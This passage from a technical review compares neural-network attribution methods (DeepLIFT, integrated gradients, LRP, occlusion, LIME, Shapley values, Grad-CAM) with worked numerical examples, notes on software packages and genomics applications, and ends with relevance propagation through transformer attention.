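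DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same attribution as gradient times input if a network has no biases, uses only ReLUs and has an all-zero reference. Every neuron is then 0 on the reference, so the ratio g is f(z)/z. This is 1 when a ReLU is active and 0 when it isn't, the same as the gradient. The alarm network saturates only because its hidden neuron has a bias of 1.

Integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network along its path, whereas Rescale averages the slope of each nonlinear function separately and multiplies the averages. Rescale is faster, but the two methods are not generally equivalent. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Rescale as a layer-by-layer version of integrated gradients that should give similar results when there are few layers. In experiments on digits, photographs and film reviews, Ancona and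 colleagues found a very high correlation between the two methods, except in a recurrent network that multiplies the outputs of neurons together.

### Equal networks with unequal scores

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. They call the property it lacks implementation invariance. Their example consists of these two networks:

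f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The sums inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both outputs are then 0. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both outputs are 1. The reference is 0 for both inputs.

In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1. The outer multiplier is therefore 0.5, and Rescale gives x₁ a contribution of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and x₂ a contribution of −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. In g, the inner ReLU for x₁ rises from 0 to 2 as x₁ rises by 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1, so x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1.

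The scores differ because the two networks subtract the 1 at different points. Network f subtracts it after combining the inputs, so Rescale scales both contributions down. Network g subtracts it from x₁ alone, so x₂ keeps its full negative effect. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

Training can produce either version by chance, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for an explanation to depend on which one results. Their objection matters when someone compares attributions between two trained networks, because a difference may reflect only how the networks arrange the same calculation. It matters less to a user who wants to explain one fixed network, although a programmer could still change the scores by rewriting the network without changing its function. RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5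 for both networks in this example, but the rule does not guarantee that equivalent networks will get the same scores in other cases.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also discusses redundant features. DeepLIFT can give them unequal scores because its multipliers depend on the network's learned weights. Suppose that two measurements *a* and *b* are always equal and a model computes 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*. With a reference of zero, *a* gets 90% of the credit. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and deletion would produce the same split, since Ancona and colleagues prove that they agree with DeepLIFT on a weighted sum. The split correctly describes the model, but a doctor shouldn't conclude from it that *a* is more informative than *b*.

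### Multiplication and max-pooling

The rules so far cover weighted sums and functions of one input, but many networks also multiply neurons together. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, a gate multiplies another value to control how much of it passes through. Attention layers in newer networks multiply neurons too.

Suppose a gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3 to give 6, and everything is 0 on the reference. There are at least three ways to divide the 6:

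| Treatment of the product | Gate | Other value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half of the joint effect to each | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gate as a fixed weight | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With ordinary gradients, the total is twice the actual change, so completeness fails. Ancona and colleagues therefore advise against using their version of DeepLIFT on such networks. The second treatment, from the 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues, gives each factor a multiplier equal to the other factor's reference value plus half of that other factor's difference from its reference. The third gives the gate no credit, even when it determines whether anything passes through. Kundaje Lab recommends DeepSHAP, which averages over several references, because its rule preserves completeness and can give credit to the gate.

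Max-pooling layers cause a different problem. They pass on the largest of several values, which may come from one neuron on the reference and another on the input. Suppose two neurons have values of 5 and 1 on the reference, and 2 and 4 on the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 4. With an ordinary gradient, only the second neuron gets a contribution, and its rise of 3 counts as +3 even though the output fell by 1. The 2016 preprint assigns the whole change to the current maximum, so the second neuron gets −1. The total is now correct, but the negative contribution goes to the neuron that rose, even though the output fell because the first neuron dropped.

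Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) list max-pooling as an open question, and neither of their test networks used it. The DeepSHAP software assigns the change in the max-pooling output either to the neuron with the maximum value on the input or to the one with the maximum value on the reference. The Kundaje Lab notes that completeness can fail only when the reference varies from place to place. It has not found such failures to be a serious problem in practice.

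### Differences between software packages

Two packages that offer "DeepLIFT" can use different rules. Kundaje Lab's original software supports RevealCancel, but it was last tested with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, both old versions. Most newer packages override gradients instead, which works for more kinds of networks but makes RevealCancel hard to implement. *DeepLift* in Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, supports only Rescale.

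| Software | Rules | Points to check |
|---|---|---|
| Kundaje Lab's deeplift | Rescale, RevealCancel | Supports few layer types and needs old libraries |
| DeepExplain, from Ancona and colleagues | Rescale | Uses ordinary gradients for multiplication |
| DeepSHAP, in the shap package | Rescale | Has its own rules for multiplication and max-pooling |
| Captum | Rescale | Can't reach the parts inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM |
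| innsight, from Koenen and Wright | Rescale, RevealCancel | Falls back on Rescale if another layer separates the weighted sum from its activation |

Koenen and Wright compared their package with the others on 1,600 small untrained networks. Most results agreed to within a millionth, but a few differed by up to a thousandth in networks whose hyperbolic tangent activations had saturated. DeepSHAP scores from the shap package differed more, mainly because of max-pooling. On standard layers, the choice of package matters little as long as the rule is the same.

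Custom layers are riskier. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates this with BPNet, a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. tangermeme is a toolkit for analysing such models, and its version of DeepLIFT, like Captum's, keeps a list of nonlinear operations. It treats any other operation as linear, so the attributions are wrong if a custom layer uses a nonlinear operation that is not on the list.

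BPNet has two outputs. The first is the total amount of binding, for which tangermeme and Captum gave identical attributions that satisfied completeness. The second is a profile of 1,000 numbers, which the analyst must combine into one. The layer that did this contained a softmax that was not on the list of registered nonlinear operations, and the sum of the contributions differed from the true change in the output by 0.66 to 1.40 across 20 references. After the user registered the layer as nonlinear, the error fell below one millionth.

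Completeness is thus a useful test of the software, and tangermeme's *deep lift shap* function warns by default when the error exceeds 0.001. The test has to be run before any correction that breaks completeness. In the same demonstration, Captum reported errors of 2.3 to 3.8 for correct attributions because it ran the check after such a correction, which accounts for the fact that one DNA letter at a position excludes the other three. The check also can't detect a bad division of the credit, since scores of 0 and 1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5.

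### Where DeepLIFT is used now

DeepLIFT is most clearly established today in regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA sequences control genes. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) cites it alongside SHAP, integrated gradients and tangermeme. Researchers in this field often use DeepLIFT with multiple references, a combination called DeepLIFT/SHAP.

A suitable reference is fairly easy to produce in genomics, according to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*. By default, the toolkit shuffles each sequence 20 times in a way that breaks up the motifs but keeps the number of each pair of neighbouring letters the same.

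Speed is another reason to use DeepLIFT, because each extra reference adds to the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps per reference. With 20 references and 50 steps, that makes 1,000 gradient computations for one sequence, where DeepLIFT needs 20. The difference becomes large when a laboratory wants to explain predictions for many thousands of sequences. Researchers can then use TF-MoDISco, a separate program from Kundaje Lab, to look for patterns that recur among the high-scoring letters.

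DeepLIFT also works on biological data other than sequences. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Augmentation of Small RNA Expression Profiles*, Fiosina, Fiosins and Bonn (2020) trained networks to predict a sample's tissue, sex and age group from the amounts of small RNA molecules in it. Using a database of 4,243 samples, they achieved an average accuracy of 96.5% for tissue. They then applied DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference. The scores varied widely between samples, so they averaged the scores to find the RNAs that mattered for each tissue.

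The 300 highest-scoring RNAs for each tissue included many with known links to it. Those for brain samples, for instance, were associated with the brain and spinal cord. Fiosina and colleagues take this as evidence that DeepLIFT finds biologically relevant molecules. These links show that the scores are plausible, but a network could also rely on signals that biologists don't expect, and comparing the scores with known biology wouldn't reveal whether DeepLIFT had missed those signals.

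Other recent genomics studies use different methods. *BaGGLS* (2025) trained five small networks on synthetic DNA and applied integrated gradients. It then combined the single-letter scores into motif scores and used a statistical model to look for pairs of motifs that act together. An attribution has only one number per feature, so it can't express such pairs directly. The statistical model can't recover an effect that the networks missed.

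*The Dark Regulome* (2026) studied 30,448 DNA elements with three much larger models. It relied mainly on in-silico mutagenesis, which changes the sequence and measures the effect on the model's output, and used integrated gradients as a check. It mainly warns about models that learn to predict DNA letters from their surroundings. Removing an element that helps to predict its neighbours lowers such a model's score whether or not the element regulates any gene, so a ranking of elements by their effect on the model can reflect how predictable the sequence is. DeepLIFT would have the same problem, because even a faithful attribution can only explain the output the model was trained to produce.

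## Gradient, Shapley and perturbation methods, and when to choose each

DeepLIFT needs access to every layer of a network and a rule for each kind of layer. Gradient methods need only the gradients that standard software already computes. Perturbation methods need only the model's predictions, which they compare as they change the input, so they also work when an analyst can query a model but not inspect its internals. The computation a method requires is usually measured by the number of passes it makes through the network. A forward pass computes a prediction, and a backward pass computes the gradients for all the features at once.

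### Gradients

The gradient method scores feature i by ∂f/∂xᵢ, and gradient times input scores it by xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Both take one forward and one backward pass.

Ancona and colleagues use two investments to show how the gradient differs from gradient times input. Someone's capital in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives contributions of $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first. The gradient is useful for deciding what to change, and gradient times input for finding out where a result came from.

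Gradient times input extends the slope at x in a straight line back to zero, so it underestimates a feature's contribution when the output has flattened. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, while the slope, 5e^(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034. Gradient times input therefore gives the feature a contribution of 0.034, about 3% of the change it caused.

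Gradients are also noisy in deep networks, where they can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding small random numbers to many copies of the input and averaging the gradients. This takes one forward and one backward pass per copy. Sarpong and Commey note that the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the average prediction over the noisy copies. This isn't true of the many implementations that take the gradients' absolute values before averaging.

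Smoothing doesn't fix saturation. In the example above, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average slope at x = 1 only from 0.034 to 0.038. More noise would raise it further, but the attribution would then describe a wide region around the input rather than the input.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole distance from the reference x′ to the input:

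IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. In the saturated example the reference is 0, so the integral is ∫₀¹ 5e^(−5α) dα = 1 − e^(−5) = 0.993, and the feature now gets credit for the whole change in the output.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of each feature's slope times that feature's own rate of change. Integrating each term along the line gives that feature's contribution, and the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

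Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. The usual 20 to 300 steps bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Their formula uses the slope at the end of each step. For the saturated example, it gives 0.874 with 20 steps, 0.944 with 50 and 0.985 with 300. Using the slope at the middle of each step gives 0.983 with only 10. An analyst can detect too few steps by comparing the total with the actual change in the output.

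The straight line is one of many possible paths from the reference to the input. Every smooth path gives contributions with the same total, but the division among features can differ. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), the straight line gives each feature 0.5. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because the slope with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which is still 0 while x₁ changes.

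Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight-line path with a proof about symmetry. Suppose that swapping two features never changes the output, and that the two are equal to each other in the input and also in the reference. It seems fair to give them equal contributions, and the straight line is the only single path that always does. Averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can also treat such features equally.

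Integrated gradients typically fails because of the intermediate points on the path from the reference to the input. A photograph at 10% brightness is unlike anything in the training data, and the gradients there can be erratic, yet they count as much as the gradients near the real image. Two variants change the path to address this. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it, while guided integrated gradients uses the gradients along the way to determine the path. According to Sarpong and Commey, guided integrated gradients keeps completeness but loses the guarantee of symmetry. Expected gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, keeps straight paths but averages over many references drawn from the data.

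### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a neuron's relevance is its share of the output score. The simplest rule computes the relevance of neuron i as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where the j are the neurons in the next layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and zⱼ = bⱼ + Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ is the sum that neuron j receives, including its bias. The method needs one forward and one backward pass and no reference.

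The simple rule also attributes part of the output to the biases. In the alarm network of the first section, the output neuron computes y = 1 − h, and h is 0 when both laboratory values are abnormal. The whole output of 1 then comes from the bias, so the rule attributes nothing to the two inputs and fails on saturation just as the gradient does.

LRP has another weakness when an activation function is not 0 at 0. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP multiplies by f(z)/z at each activation, where an ordinary gradient would use the slope. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, this factor is about 50, although the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25. A few features can then receive unjustifiably large scores. In their experiments, LRP gave no meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations. They tested ε-LRP, which adds a small constant ε to the denominator, but this only limits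 the problem.

LRP has many other rules, and its supporters recommend different ones for different layers. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers rarely use the method to its full capacity because most packages offer only the simple rules. It lists Captum, for example, as supporting ε-LRP without a way to assign rules to layers, which the paper's own package, Zennit, allows. Better rules can improve the results, but they give the analyst more choices to justify, and two studies that report using "LRP" may have computed different things.

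### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, the deletion method of the first section, gives feature i a contribution of

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = x′ᵢ)

Occlusion takes one forward pass for the original input and one for each feature. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so analysts usually cover patches instead. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduce the number of passes to 197. Patch size also affects the result. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, the heat map focused on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches were large.

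As in the alarm network, occlusion misses evidence when another feature duplicates it. Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with integrated gradients on an image of a handwritten zero, removing pixels in the order each method ranked them. At first, the score changed faster with occlusion's ranking. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They conclude that occlusion is better at finding the few features that matter most individually, and that integrated gradients is better at capturing the combined effect of many features.

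LIME removes several features at a time. It has four steps:

1. Switch off random subsets of the features and record the model's prediction for each sample.
2. Give more weight to samples that are closer to the original input.
3. Fit the explanation model from the first section, g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ, to the predictions, with zᵢ = 1 for a feature that is on.
4. Report the fitted φᵢ as the contributions.

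The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where f(z) is the prediction for sample z, π(z) is the sample's weight and Ω(g) penalises using many features. Each sample takes one forward pass. For an image, the features are usually regions, and the average colour of the neighbouring pixels replaces a region that is off.

LIME works on any model, but its result depends on settings that have no clear justification, especially how quickly the weight given to samples falls with distance from the input. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the samples may all fall in the flat part of a saturated function, in which case the contributions come out near zero. Koenen and Wright consider approaches of this kind barely applicable to modern deep networks with large inputs, because every sample needs its own pass through the network and the number of samples grows with the number of features. Grouping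 pixels into regions makes the method feasible for images but loses detail.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the question of which features to remove first by considering every order. Starting from the reference, the features enter one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it enters. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For d features,

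φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of features that don't include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S have entered before i in a random order.

The function min(i₁, i₂) outputs 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). If i₁ changes from 0 to 3 first, the output stays at 0, so i₁ gets 0. When i₂ then changes from 0 to 1, the output rises to 1, so i₂ gets 1. In the other order, i₂ gets 0 and i₁ gets 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 0.5.

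The proof by Lundberg and Lee that singles out Shapley values takes v as fixed and relies on three properties:

- Local accuracy: the contributions and φ₀ add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same in every combination of the other features, its contribution doesn't fall.

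Integrated gradients doesn't satisfy consistency. Suppose a model computes 0.2 · i₁ · i₂, again at (3, 1). Adding i₁ raises the output by 0 without i₂ and by 0.6 with it. If a developer replaces this model with min(i₁, i₂), these effects become 0 and 1, so i₁ now matters at least as much in every case. But its contribution under integrated gradients falls from 0.3 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Someone comparing the two versions could conclude from integrated gradients that the new one ignores i₁.

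The main obstacle to using Shapley values is the computation they require. There are 2ᵈ combinations of d features, which is 1,024 for 10 features and more than a million for 20. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features. An analyst can sample random feature orders instead, but each order takes one pass through the network per feature, so an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 passes per order.

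KernelSHAP needs fewer samples for similar accuracy. It fits the same kind of weighted sum as LIME, without the penalty, and gives each sample the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|)]

where |z| is the number of features that are on and C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. With four features, samples with one or three features on get a weight of 0.25, and samples with two get 0.125. The sample with everything on and the sample with everything off get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match them exactly and so guarantees completeness. If the regression includes every combination, the result is exactly the Shapley values. With a random selection it is an estimate.

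LIME and KernelSHAP can use the same samples and still give different attributions because they weight the samples differently. For min(i₁, i₂) at (3, 1), with features turned off by setting them to 0, the four samples have outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. KernelSHAP gives each feature 0.5, for a total of 1. If LIME halves a sample's weight for each feature that is off, it gives each feature 0.67, for a total of 1.33.

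DeepSHAP is faster than KernelSHAP because it uses DeepLIFT's backward pass, but it only approximates Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee derive the approximation by assuming that the features are independent and the network is linear. Sarpong and Commey call DeepSHAP exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one reference, but the minimum network in the previous section is a counterexample. It consists of linear steps and one ReLU, and DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule gives 0 and 1 where the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5.

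### Two meanings of an absent feature

A network needs a value for every input, so computing v(S) requires a rule for filling in the features outside S. When features are correlated, two reasonable rules give different Shapley values.

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The interventional rule replaces an absent feature with values drawn independently of the features that are present, while the conditional rule uses only values compatible with those features.

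| Features present | Prediction, interventional | Prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Under the interventional rule, knowing x₂ doesn't affect the values drawn for x₁, so the average prediction stays at 0. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the prediction is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives contributions of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ under the interventional rule, and 0.5 each under the conditional rule.

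In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional rules depends on the application. The interventional rule suits debugging and credit scoring. A credit applicant wants to know which entries the model used, because changing an unused entry wouldn't change the decision. The conditional rule is more useful to a biologist looking for genes linked to a disease. If two genes always vary together, the model may have picked one of them by chance, and the biologist would want to see both.

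The conditional rule can also help an auditor detect proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender uses a harmless-looking variable as a stand-in for a protected one. The rule can give credit to the protected variable even if the model never uses it directly, and so reveal the proxy. For the same reason, this credit is not evidence that the model used the protected variable itself. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers such credit misleading, and gives an example in which an imperfect copy of a variable receives credit although the model does not use the copy.

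Each rule also has a practical problem. The interventional rule creates impossible inputs. If a patient's blood pressure is 180/120 and the rule replaces the first number with an average of 110, the model receives 110/120, where the upper pressure is below the lower one. The network has never seen such a case, so its output may mean little. The conditional rule avoids this, but it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, which can be as hard as building the original model. Its results also depend on which columns are in the data. Adding a second unused copy of x₁ to the example would reduce the contribution of x₁ from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model stays the same.

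Researchers still disagree about which rule should be the general default. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the interventional rule for almost all uses, and Aas, Jullum and Løland, who reject it for risk management because of the impossible inputs it creates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the question a source of controversy. The safest practice is to state which rule the software applied, because "SHAP" can refer to either. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional rule but then assume independence to simplify computation, and KernelSHAP uses the interventional rule by default.

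Occlusion and LIME raise the same issue whenever they replace part of the input with grey or zero. Prediction difference analysis, a variant of occlusion, fills each patch with values that are plausible given the surrounding pixels, so it is a conditional method.

### Grad-CAM

The late layer that Grad-CAM uses in a convolutional image network produces a stack of small grids called activation maps, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives map k the weight

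αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

which is the average gradient of the class score over the Z positions p in the map. It then computes max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ) at every position and stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image. This takes one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, because the gradients don't have to reach the input.

The heat map leaves out evidence against the class because the method sets negative totals to zero. Averaging the gradient can also hide evidence. If the gradient is +1 over the left half of a feature map and −1 over the right half, the average is 0, and the feature map disappears from the explanation even though the network uses it. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradients and activations position by position.

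Grad-CAM also has the saturation problem because it relies on gradients. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Score-CAM uses each activation map as a mask over the image, and Ablation-CAM removes each map and measures the fall in the score. Both need a forward pass for every map, and a layer can have hundreds of maps.

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) treat each activation map as a feature and weight it by its Shapley value. To test this on the VGG16 network, they kept only the highlighted parts of each photograph and measured how far the probability of the class fell, where a smaller fall is better. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the average fall was 22.9% when they estimated the Shapley values from one random order and 16.7% when they used 100. On ImageNet, it improved only from 28.2% to 27.5%, so the extra computation didn't always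 help much.

Their faster method, LIFT-CAM, runs DeepLIFT from the output back to the activation maps in a single backward pass. It gives the exact Shapley values if all the layers in between are linear, as they are after the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because DeepLIFT's approximation errors come from nonlinear layers.

### Where the methods agree

For min(i₁, i₂) at (3, 1), the methods fall into groups:

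| Method | i₁ | i₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, simple rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, halving the weight per missing feature | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated gradients gives all the credit to i₂ because i₂ is the smaller number at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Shapley values also account for combinations where one input is missing, such as (3, 0) and (0, 1). RevealCancel matches the Shapley values here because Shrikumar and colleagues designed it to approximate them more closely.

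The first four methods agree because the network has only ReLUs and no biases, and the reference is zero. Halving the input to such a network halves the value of every neuron, so the slope is the same all along the line from the reference and averaging it changes nothing. In the alarm network, which has biases, gradient times input and LRP give 0 and 0, while integrated gradients and Rescale give 0.5 and 0.5.

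Ancona and colleagues prove several equivalences of this kind:

- Gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT with Rescale and occlusion all agree on a linear model, if the reference is zero.
- ε-LRP equals gradient times input if every activation is a ReLU. Biases don't matter.
- ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with Rescale and a zero reference if the network has no biases and its activations are 0 at 0, as ReLU and tanh are.

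A real network can come close to the linear case. On a shallow network trained to classify film reviews, all five methods gave practically the same results because each word contributed almost independently of the others. On a linear model, Shapley values also agree with these methods if absent values are filled in independently. Each Shapley value is then the feature's weight times its difference from its average, or from zero if zero is the reference.

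These results affect how much weight to give to agreement between methods. If LRP and gradient times input produce the same heat map for a ReLU network, the second map adds no evidence, since the two calculations are the same. Agreement between integrated gradients and occlusion is more informative, because the two need not agree unless the network is close to linear.

Gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion are implementation invariant, meaning that they give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. LIME is too, apart from variation caused by its random sampling. These methods use only the model's outputs or its true gradients with respect to the inputs. DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant, and LRP and Grad-CAM are not guaranteed to be, because they depend on the network's inner layers.

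### Cost and choice

In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) reviewed about 409 studies of brain data and found that researchers often pick a method without considering its known weaknesses. They advise choosing a method based on the type of model, the task, the available computing power and the form of explanation the user needs, and warn that one method can rarely replace another.

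Limited computing power is enough to rule out many methods. The following times assume each pass takes a hundredth of a second and the computer handles one pass at a time. Processing many inputs together would shorten the longer times considerably.

| Method and settings | Passes | Time | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or gradient times input | 2 | 0.02 s | Only in special cases |
| LRP | 2 | 0.02 s | Adds up to the score if biases take no share |
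| Grad-CAM | Less than 2 | Under 0.02 s | No |
| DeepSHAP, 20 references | About 40 | 0.4 s | Yes, on supported layers |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 100 | 1 s | No |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 1 s | Yes, apart from rounding in the sum |
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 197 | 2 s | No |
| Score-CAM, 512 maps | 513 | 5 s | No |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 10 s | No |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 samples and 100 references | 100,000 | 17 min | Yes |
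| Exact Shapley values, 20 regions and one reference | 1,048,576 | 2.9 h | Yes |

KernelSHAP is so slow here because it fills in the absent features from each of the 100 references. With a single reference, it would take as long as LIME. A small model of a patient's laboratory values may take far less than a hundredth of a second per pass, which can make even exact Shapley values practical for a dozen features.

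Completeness matters when a display presents contributions as parts of a total, such as dollars of an insurance premium. It matters less when a user only needs to see which parts of a scan influenced the network's prediction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, so the choice between them depends on the question being asked. Integrated gradients suits questions about a gradual change from the reference to the input, while Shapley values suit questions about features that are either present or missing, such as a test that a doctor did or didn't order.

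| Access to the model | Input | Time per prediction | Completeness needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | Table with up to about 15 features | Minutes | Yes | Exact Shapley values |
| Predictions only | Table with dozens of features | Minutes | Yes | KernelSHAP |
| Predictions only | Image or text | Seconds | No | Occlusion of patches or words, or LIME if features may duplicate one another |
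| Gradients | Image, text or table | About a second | Yes | Integrated gradients |
| Gradients | Any, when the question is about small changes | Hundredths of a second | No | Gradient, or SmoothGrad if the result is noisy and a second is available |
| All layers | DNA or other data with many predictions to explain | Hundredths of a second | Yes | DeepLIFT, or DeepSHAP for several references |
| All layers | Photograph or scan in a convolutional network | Hundredths of a second | No | Grad-CAM, or LIFT-CAM if gradients saturate |
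| All layers | Any, if no reference is suitable and tested rules exist for the network | Hundredths of a second | Only for the score itself | LRP |

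## Attribution in transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers, which contain operations that the rules in the previous sections don't handle well. They also generate answers one token (a word or word piece) at a time, so an answer is a series of predictions.

### Why the earlier rules do not carry over

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In an attention layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

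O = A · V, where A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of each key. DeepLIFT's Linear rule needs fixed weights, so it doesn't apply to the product AV, where both the attention weights A and the values V depend on the input. Gradient times input counts this product twice, as it did with the LSTM gate. The attention weights alone are not an adequate explanation either, because a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 adds nothing to the output.

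Normalisation layers can also make gradient explanations unreliable. A common type divides every number in a list by the root mean square of the whole list, so each output depends on all the inputs. The inputs 3 and 4 become 0.85 and 1.13, and so do 6 and 8. Because scaling the inputs equally leaves the outputs unchanged, the contributions that gradient times input assigns for each output sum to 0. For the first output, 0.85, the two contributions are 0.54 and −0.54. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable gradient explanations in transformers.

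For generated text, the analyst must also decide which predictions to explain. The probability of a whole statement is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the source text, the question and the answer so far. If the first sentence of an answer copies a fact from the source, the model can use that copy when it generates a later sentence. The source may then receive a low attribution score for the later sentence, even though the fact came from it.

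### Relevance propagation through attention

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend layer-wise relevance propagation with rules for these operations:

- A weighted sum divides its relevance by the ε-LRP rule from the previous section.
- A function with one input passes all its relevance to that input.
- A normalisation layer passes relevance back unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant.
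- A product gives half of its relevance to each factor.
- A softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ gives input i a relevance of xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ ΣⱼRⱼ), where the Rⱼ are the relevances of its outputs.

Suppose two source tokens have values of 4 and 0 and attention scores of 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 3, all of it from the first token. If the output's relevance is also 3, the first token's value and attention weight each get 1.5. The softmax rule passes 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41 back to the attention score, and the query and key share it equally. The other 1.09 counts as a bias, because softmax gives equal, nonzero weights when all its inputs are zero. The final contributions therefore need not add up to the logit.

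CP-LRP, the method from *XAI for Transformers*, treats the attention weights as fixed. It assigns all the relevance to the value and none to the query or key, so it can't explain why the network attended to a particular token.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements AttnLRP as gradient times input with modified backward rules, much as Ancona and colleagues did for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. AttnLRP needs only one backward pass, so memory is a greater constraint than time. Achtibat and colleagues ran out of memory on a machine with 160 GB of GPU memory when they explained a 70-billion-parameter model's predictions on longer texts.

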